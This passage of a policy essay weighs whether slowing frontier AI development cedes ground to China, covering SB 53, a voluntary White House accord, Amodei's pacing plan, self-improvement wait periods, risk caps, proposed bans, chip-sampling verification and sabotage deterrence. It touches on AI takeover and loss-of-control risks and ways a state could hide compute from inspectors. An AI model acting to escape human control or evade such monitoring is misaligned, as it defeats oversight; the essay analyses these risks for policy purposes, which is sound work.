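California has placed conditions on frontier AI development since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they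 use internally. The act protects employees who report dangers, and violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million each. It doesn't require outside audits, and developers don't need state approval to release a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on audits but is voluntary. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and try to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company chooses who examines it and how. Trump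 called the accord "morally binding". Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

At the signing Trump also said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," almost the same words he had used two weeks earlier to dismiss a slowdown. Either he did not think audits would make the United States lose its lead, or he doubted that a voluntary promise would change anything.

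Amodei wants legal requirements for AI development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November sequel to the September essay proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes the first three, which set conditions on development: companies would assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally; independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe; and outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

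The embedded evaluators are the most unusual of these. They would have much the same access as employees, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Because they would work alongside the staff during training, they need not add a stage at the end, unlike a test that can block a model.

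The rival-advantage argument defeats a condition only if premise 1 holds for research as well as sales. SB 53 and the accord probably delay research by days at most. A rule requiring an assessment before each training run could delay it more. If each run took six months and each assessment added one month, research would fall behind by about 1.7 months a year. A seven-month lead would then last about four years, even against a rival that never slowed (premises 2 and 3). Someone who objects to such a rule has to believe that the assessments would take much longer or that the rule would expand.

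### Conditions that widen the lead

Some conditions slow the rival more than the leader, which makes premise 1 irrelevant to them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If Chinese intelligence stole the weights of the best American model, it could run that model immediately, and the United States would lose most of its lead.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and gave better protection of the model's weights and improved alignment as its reasons. Suppose a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. Even if every American laboratory stopped for those six weeks, or about 1.4 months, the expected lead saved would equal the lead lost if the delay lowered the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points,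 since a fifth of seven months is 1.4. Nobody outside the company can say whether the work achieves that much, but a delay for security, unlike one for paperwork, can make up for some or all of the lead it uses.

Checks on who is using a model have a similar effect, because they help to catch both criminals and the proxy accounts through which Chinese companies collect training data. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, and nobody can distil from those models in the meantime.

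Embedded evaluators could help a rival state, because every outsider with an employee's access is another person whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. A law that required such evaluators would also need to require that they be vetted as strictly as the company's own engineers.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

The September essay set out three steps, which did not have to come in strict order. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman said he agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

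The second step is the one a group of allies could take without China. Nearly all the leading Western models are American, so allied governments matter more for their influence over where chips go than for the developers they host. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. Allied rules would also stop an American company from avoiding a limit by training its models abroad.

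Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into proposals for Congress. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and his fifth would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that U.S. states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To hold China back, he supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

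Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of the rival-advantage argument. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the country's lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. A company that slows down while its competitors do not loses ground mostly to them. Premise 1 therefore fails for the country, even though the delay hurt the company.

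### How far a country can slow alone

Amodei's main concession to the rival-advantage argument, in a passage that Qian quotes, is that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries. Amodei writes that if democracies slow by more than this lead, Chinese projects that do not slow will pull ahead.

He hopes that slowing development would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but he estimates the lead over China at six to 12 months most of the time. If the delay can be no longer than that lead, he cannot get the time he wants without China's agreement.

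His limit is too strict, though, if the rival learns from the leader. In the formula *L* − *d* + *r*, he is in effect assuming that the rival's delay, *r*, is zero. If a share *s* of the rival's pace depends on the leader's, a delay of *d* months at home also delays the rival by *s* × *d*. The two draw level when *L* − *d* + *s* × *d* = 0, so the longest delay the leader can afford is

*d* = *L* ÷ (1 − *s*)

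A country with a seven-month lead can delay its own development by seven months before its rival catches up if the rival's progress is independent, by a little over nine if a quarter of the rival's pace depends on the leader's, and by 14 if half does. The total is the same whether the leader slows sharply for a short time or gently for a long one. The United States could therefore take an extra year if Chinese developers are about half dependent on American ones, but this would use up nearly the whole lead. Taking two years would require them to be about 70 per cent dependent, which is hard to believe.

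Premise 1 holds by design for slowing, and the objection succeeds on timing if the planned delay is longer than *L* ÷ (1 − *s*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. mtslive suggests measuring how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models, which would help estimate *s*.

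### A speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is the most concrete part of Amodei's plan. A company that finished a frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a wait of perhaps nine months.

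A fixed wait between generations of models slows fast progress more than slow progress. If each generation takes *g* months to build, and work on the next can't begin until a wait of *w* months is over, the pace falls to *g* ÷ (*g* + *w*) of what it was.

| Time to build one generation | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 67% | 40% |
| 3 months | 87% | 50% | 25% |
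| 1 month | 68% | 25% | 10% |

The table overstates the loss, because engineers and older models would keep working during the wait. While people still do most of the research, the rule might delay development very little. It would cause a large delay only if AI systems began to produce new generations in weeks, which is when Amodei thinks humans most need time to study each one. People who doubt that this will happen have less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to hardly slow anyone.

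The same property makes the rule dangerous if the rival reaches that stage too. If each generation took one month, a leader subject to a 90-day wait would move at a quarter of its possible speed, and a Chinese laboratory without the rule could overtake it even with much less compute. Premise 3 matters far more for this rule than for an audit.

### Other designs for slowing

The AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in about a week and calls it tentative. The paper presents four options, including a nine-month wait. The simplest is a temporary halt, meant to last only until something better is ready.

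Another option is to divide each company's compute. At least 70 per cent might go to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the division. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it to improve its models would give those improvements to its competitors. The auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research.

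Those competitors include Chinese ones, so publication could speed up the rival that the policy is supposed to keep behind. The cut in compute would also be severe. The writers assume that safety research would improve capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute, for a total of 10 per cent. If companies now spend half their compute on research and development, that is a fivefold cut, or 2.3 halvings. IFP's estimates imply a loss of 3.25 months per halving, so the cut would eventually shorten the lead by about seven and a half months, which is roughly all of it, unless weaker American models also slowed China down. The writers model these limits as starting only when AI can fully automate coding, when a month of progress may no longer mean what it does today.

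Their preferred option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1 per cent a month. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, using a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. In their example, going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and the cap reduces this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

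A 40 per cent risk is frighteningly high, even if it is an improvement, and it depends on how long the cap lasts. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent risk a month reach a combined risk of 40 per cent after about 17 months. If they moved more slowly and took three years under the same monthly cap, the combined risk would be 66 per cent. A longer slowdown therefore needs a lower monthly cap, or the extra time adds to the danger it was meant to reduce.

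ChinaTalk also credits Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought with working out how the United States might pace AI development. Leicht had called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle* in March 2026, and many supporters of pacing also distinguish it from a pause. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, as saying that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary, and to a rate "still much faster than even today's". IFP likewise thinks that paced automated research might improve models much faster than people do now.

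Suppose automating AI research would triple the American pace of development, and the government held it to one and a half times today's. If China stayed at today's pace, the American lead would still grow by half a month every month. The United States would give up a larger possible lead, but its existing lead wouldn't shrink. Anyone who objects on grounds of rivalry therefore has to expect China to automate its own research too, with about a sixteenth of the compute.

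### What restraint costs

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) gives a more general account of when slowing is worthwhile. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names three things that determine whether people can build advanced AI safely: how fast safety research advances, how well people can measure the danger, and whether they can hold back capabilities when safety requires it. Safety research takes time, so if the next generation of models arrives too soon, research and measurement won't help without the ability to hold back. He thinks people who rule out restraint, but admit it might prove necessary for survival, are in effect saying that in that case "our plan is to die".

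He acknowledges that restraint has drawbacks. It could unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments, it delays the benefits of safe AI, and it could put control of AI into fewer hands. A badly timed restriction might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Restraint could also create an "overhang", in which unused progress builds up and then arrives all at once. If the government capped training for a year while companies kept buying chips, the companies could train a far larger model the day the cap ended, and society would have had no practice with the models in between. For people worried about China, one consolation is that an overhang could let the AI leader regain lost ground quickly.

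Carlsmith also points out that algorithms are much harder to restrain than compute, because researchers can work on them without a large data center. As algorithms improve, any compute not covered by the restriction can do more. A long slowdown therefore becomes less effective over time, both at home and against a rival.

Much of what he recommends first would not reduce the lead at all. He calls it "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to slow down if strong evidence of danger appears. Trained auditors, good measurements and legal authority do not slow anyone down until a government uses them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take a similar position for IFP, favoring policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. The rival-advantage argument has almost no force against this kind of preparation unless having the power to restrict makes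 governments more likely to use it, which is the ratchet Krishnan describes.

But officials could abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a reasonable worry. The AI Futures Project concedes that a cap on risk would let a government single out a company it disliked, because risk estimates are partly subjective. A compute limit that applies equally to all companies is cruder but harder to misuse.

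### Whether any slowing is a gift to China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would help China. Leavy sees two ways to win in AI, owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first, and he thinks the plan threatens both.

His point about open-weight models is stronger. Amodei wants someone to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. China is ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Requiring every model to be recallable would make it illegal for American companies to release competing open-weight models. But legislators could apply the rule only to the most capable systems. Releasing the weights of those systems would give them to China too, so it wouldn't help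 protect an American lead.

The point about superintelligence depends on premises 2, 3 and 5 in their strongest forms. China would have to be close enough that a delay would let it build superintelligence first, and being first would have to be decisive. If so, even a short delay at the wrong time could be disastrous, but it would not follow that every delay helps China. Leavy's objection also leaves out the possibility that neither country controls what it builds.

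### How large a lead is large enough

Qian sees a problem with the plan to build a larger lead first and slow down later. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", but the people Qian asked in Washington could not say how large it had to be. She thinks the difficulty is psychological, because Americans worry that the benchmarks miss something or that China has a hidden advantage, and a larger lead does not remove that fear. She predicts that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

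One answer is a law that restricts development while the measured lead stays above a stated threshold and loosens automatically if the rival comes closer. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar for its cap on risk, which the government could relax if China accelerated and tighten if China adopted rules of its own. This design makes premise 2 false, so a critic has to argue that the threshold is too low or that nobody can measure the lead well enough.

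The threshold would have to cover the smallest useful lead, the time it takes to return to full speed, and the likely measurement error. If these were two, one and two months, the restriction would end when the lead fell to five months. Starting from a seven-month lead, the leader could work at half pace for eight months against a half-dependent rival, gaining four months for safety work, or for four months against an independent one, gaining two. Either gain is much less than Amodei wants, but it is a specific figure that an opponent can dispute.

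Measurement is a serious weakness. In July 2026 two indexes put Kimi K3 on opposite sides of a three-month gap, so a rule with that threshold would have ended under one index and continued under the other. American companies that disliked the restriction could keep their best models out of the tests to make the lead look smaller, so the testers would need access to unreleased models. Chinese companies could also hold back strong models to keep the American restriction in place, and no American inspector could check.

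The effect on Beijing is hard to predict. Fear of an American sprint would give the Chinese government a reason not to provoke one by closing the gap, but a government that wants dominance would learn exactly how close it could come before the Americans sped up.

A rule of this kind would also lift the restriction just as the two countries drew close, when safety is most at risk. In the race models, competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched and know each other's strength. A model that developers cannot control is no safer to train when a Chinese laboratory is four months behind instead of six. The rule makes sense for someone who fears a Chinese lead more than loss of control but still wants to use any spare time well, while someone who fears loss of control more would want the restriction to hold.

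### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that wanted to slow down together could face problems under American antitrust law, regardless of what China does. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements among competitors to limit output as one of the most serious kinds. A promise by the leading laboratories not to train better models before a certain date could closely resemble such an agreement.

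Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Justice Department had earlier accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case in 1969. The case concerned slowing a safety technology rather than a dangerous one, but it shows that antitrust law can apply to agreements about the pace of research.

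Much of Amodei's plan avoids the antitrust problem. A company may slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, and companies may usually set common safety standards if these do not become a cover for limiting competition. The regular meetings on best practice under the White House accord seem closer to setting such standards. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement to slow down, and if anything strengthens the case for legislation. This puts the administration in an awkward position, since Bessent and Sacks told the laboratories to slow down by themselves if they were worried.

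### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety, at least when the question doesn't mention China. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question combines AI safety with data security, and some respondents may have cared only about data security.

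A poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, did mention the rivalry. Respondents chose between a careful, controlled approach that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported in July 2024 that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the wording presented caution as protection against foreign enemies, so a voter who feared China had a reason to choose it. Neither question mentioned how far ahead the United States was or how many months of that lead it would give up.

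## Prohibiting development and making agreements with the rival

If half of a rival's pace depends on the leader's progress, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months after the leader stops. Under a ban with no end date, a rival that keeps working and can make any progress of its own will eventually be ahead. The rival-advantage argument is therefore strongest against an indefinite ban that one country adopts alone.

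A ban that covered only superintelligence would not reduce the American lead at first, because American developers could keep improving their models until they came close to the forbidden level. A ban that also stopped work on today's frontier models would let China start closing the gap immediately.

### Why most advocates want an international ban

Most people who want to prohibit superintelligence agree that one country can't do it alone. They fear that nobody could control such a system, so if the United States stopped and China built one a year later, Americans would face the same danger. Their concern has little to do with American power.

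A one-country ban achieves less the more likely the rival is to go ahead alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies will build superintelligence unless a law stops them, and that anyone who builds it has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If China is 90 per cent likely to build it after an American ban, the ban cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 20 to 18 per cent, and creates a 72 per cent chance that China alone controls a superintelligence. By the break-even rule, the ban then does more harm than good if sole Chinese control is more than about 3 per cent as bad as a catastrophe. If China is only 30 per cent likely to build it, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent, the chance of sole Chinese control is 24 per cent, and the break-even figure rises to 58 per cent.

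Someone who believes that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence can defend an American ban even without a treaty. But the evidence for that belief comes from how China behaves while it is behind, and it might behave differently if an American ban gave it a chance to come first. An international ban would not depend on predicting what China would do in that case.

### What the proposals would forbid

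The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. It doesn't name any country or specify a means of enforcement. Its unusual mix of signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, none of whom can commit a government.

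That November, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until development could continue safely.

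US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Casar said AI was less regulated than "the average food truck" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). It was unclear at the time how much support the bill would get (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari later also called for a pause and a ban, and said they could not wait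 until 2027.

To answer the objection about rivals, the sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Neither document mentions China by name, and the domestic ban would take effect even if no other country joined.

Sanders had already tried a different approach in March with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. According to PC Gamer, it would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, including China.

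| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Names none |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Until development can continue safely | The United States and China lead the coalition |
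| Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Building new AI data centers | Until Congress passes a safety law | No chip exports to countries without similar laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI development | Permanently; the pause until an agency has rules | Seeks agreements but does not wait for them |

The September bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI, and a court might decide that the best models of 2026 already qualify. Because the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, the United States could then lose its best models as soon as the law took effect, and China could catch up in less than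 seven months. Casar may have seen the need for something narrower, since Reason reported in November that he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Even the temporary pause could be long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and took longer to write its main rules. If an AI agency needed two years to do both, the pause would outlast the 14 months that a seven-month lead allows against a half-dependent rival. It would also outlast the 18-month lead that IFP's figures imply if China lost both its American chips and the benefits of distillation. The bill's sponsors could shorten the pause by giving an existing agency interim powers or by setting a fixed date for the pause to end.

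### Countries that stay out

The September bill is an unconditional ban because American developers would have to stop even if developers elsewhere did not. Such a ban can start quickly, and it is the most convincing evidence a government can give that it means to stop. But it gives the rival everything it might want from an agreement before negotiations begin.

Governments can instead write a ban that takes effect only once named countries have joined and inspectors are ready. This makes premise 3 (that the rival does not slow in turn) false by design, because the leader stops only if the rival does. In the stag hunt, it removes the outcome each government fears most, holding back alone. But one reluctant country can block the whole agreement while everyone's developers carry on. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries to ratify it and is still not in force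 three decades later.

A ban can also penalize countries that stay out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. The March bill would use chip exports in a similar way. MIRI's draft goes furthest, allowing members to respond to a dangerous project with sanctions and, as a last resort, "protective actions" to stop it, whether or not the country responsible has signed.

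Withholding chips is the obvious penalty for staying out of an agreement, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China. If it would keep those controls whatever China did, they would give Beijing no reason to join. Washington can't promise to lift the controls in exchange for a ban and also rely on them indefinitely to protect its lead. An agreement might allow China more chips in facilities that inspectors monitor, but that would require a good deal of confidence in the inspectors.

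### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Monitoring would start by counting chips as they leave the factory and recording who buys them.

Software on the chips could then help confirm where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. This could show that a chip registered in Texas is not in Shenzhen, but not what the chip is doing.

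Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check that too. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and developers would declare their training runs and keep a detailed log of each. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their records matched the declared runs. If a secret run used a fraction *f* of the registered chips, inspecting *n* of them would catch it with probability

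1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a banned training run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. They would need to check about the same number whether the country had 100,000 chips or ten million. They would still need access to each facility, and the chips' records would have to be hard to forge.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods that states could eventually use to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state trying to cheat would have to get past all six. But the researchers concluded that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. A treaty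 signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely at first on cruder methods, such as shutting down large clusters and having inspectors watch them. MIRI's draft would gather chips in a limited number of sites partly for this reason.

### What they could miss

Sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about. Ten thousand undeclared H100s, each running at about 40 per cent of its top speed, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in nine and a half months. They would use roughly 14 megawatts, as much electricity as about 12,000 American homes, so a factory could plausibly hide them. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, so a hidden stock of this size would be about 1 per cent of one year's supply, though many of the chips added were weaker than an H100. American officials do not fully know where earlier chips went. In November 2026 they were investigating a chip executive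 for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The 16-chip declaration limit in MIRI's draft is low enough that anyone who stayed below it could not quickly break the training limit. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that limit of 10^24 operations. But such a low declaration limit also covers universities and small companies, which means many more sites to inspect.

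Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on compute. MIRI has estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year and, in another estimate, 60-fold. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 after 20 or 14 months respectively. Progress would presumably be slower if companies could no longer run large experiments, but the treaty still could not stay effective for long without its ban on research. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of monitoring such research could limit how long an agreement would last between countries that do not trust each other.

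He also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting all progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe. Red-lighting is easier to check. Green-lighting would require an international body to evaluate new models, and he doubts that it could do so without making member countries share algorithms and other secrets. Green-lighting would also give a lot of power to whoever granted approval. Yet an agreement without a way to approve safe development might collapse as soon as one government became impatient.

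An agreement does not have to catch every violation. It has to catch them before the cheat gets ahead:

lead after cheating = *L* − (months undetected × cheat's pace) − (months the leader needs to restart)

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when both countries stop and would need two months to restart. If the rival cheats for a year at a quarter of its normal pace, it gains three months, and the leader is still two months ahead after restarting. At half its normal pace, the rival gains six months and ends up a month ahead. So the rival-advantage argument still applies to a verified ban, but only if the rival could hide a large project for a long time. Inspectors would not need to find ten thousand chips immediately if the project using them progressed slowly.

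### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that needs no inspectors and little trust. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centers. If every state expects this, none will make an open bid for superintelligence. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

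If they are right, premise 5 (that a lead in AI gives power over other states) fails in the most important case, a decisive lead, because rivals would destroy that lead before anyone could use it. The United States could even stop first and threaten to sabotage a Chinese project that continued, and China could make the same threat against American projects.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, argue that states can't see each other's progress clearly or be sure that an attack would delay it for long. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a company might pass a dangerous level of AI during an ordinary training run. Developers could also move their work to other or better-protected data centers and keep copies of the weights. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied, in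 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that foreign spies can learn a lot about AI companies.

An attack also has to seem worth the risk of war. If a project has a 20 per cent chance of producing a decisive advantage and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that, an attack prevents defeat one time in ten. Attacking is then rational only if the government thinks defeat would be more than ten times as bad as the conflict the attack might start. A government that doubts superintelligence is near would not attack, which may be why the threat of sabotage has not visibly slowed anyone. Throughout 2026, American companies announced that AI was speeding up their own research, and there is no public evidence that China tried to stop them.

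Waiting is the most dangerous part of this strategy, because each side has to decide when a rival has gone too far, and a mistake could start a war over a project that would have failed. Wang now runs AI at Meta, one of the companies whose data centers a rival might attack. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Sabotage and agreements can work together, because clear agreements on inspection would make sabotage less likely, and the threat of sabotage might make governments more willing to accept inspection.

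### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI during Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, and the two countries then agreed to hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The talks became part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI talks, and their teams held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

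When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither statement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an incident would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of runaway agents breaking into Chinese or American infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. The channel could therefore lower the risk of accidental war, but it would not delay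 any developer.

Bessent suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to go further and had announced the voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies.

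Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

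The main result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions by itself and that people should always be involved in such decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation, and points out that China's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge that people would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

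Officials also scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Neither government appears to have published results by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain relations.

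### Whether both countries would hold back

So far the two governments have agreed only to measures that do not stop either country from training a better model, such as a hotline, shared testing methods and a promise about military decisions. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reported that he also said the United States had to stay ahead and that its laboratories were "our shield" against foreign AI.

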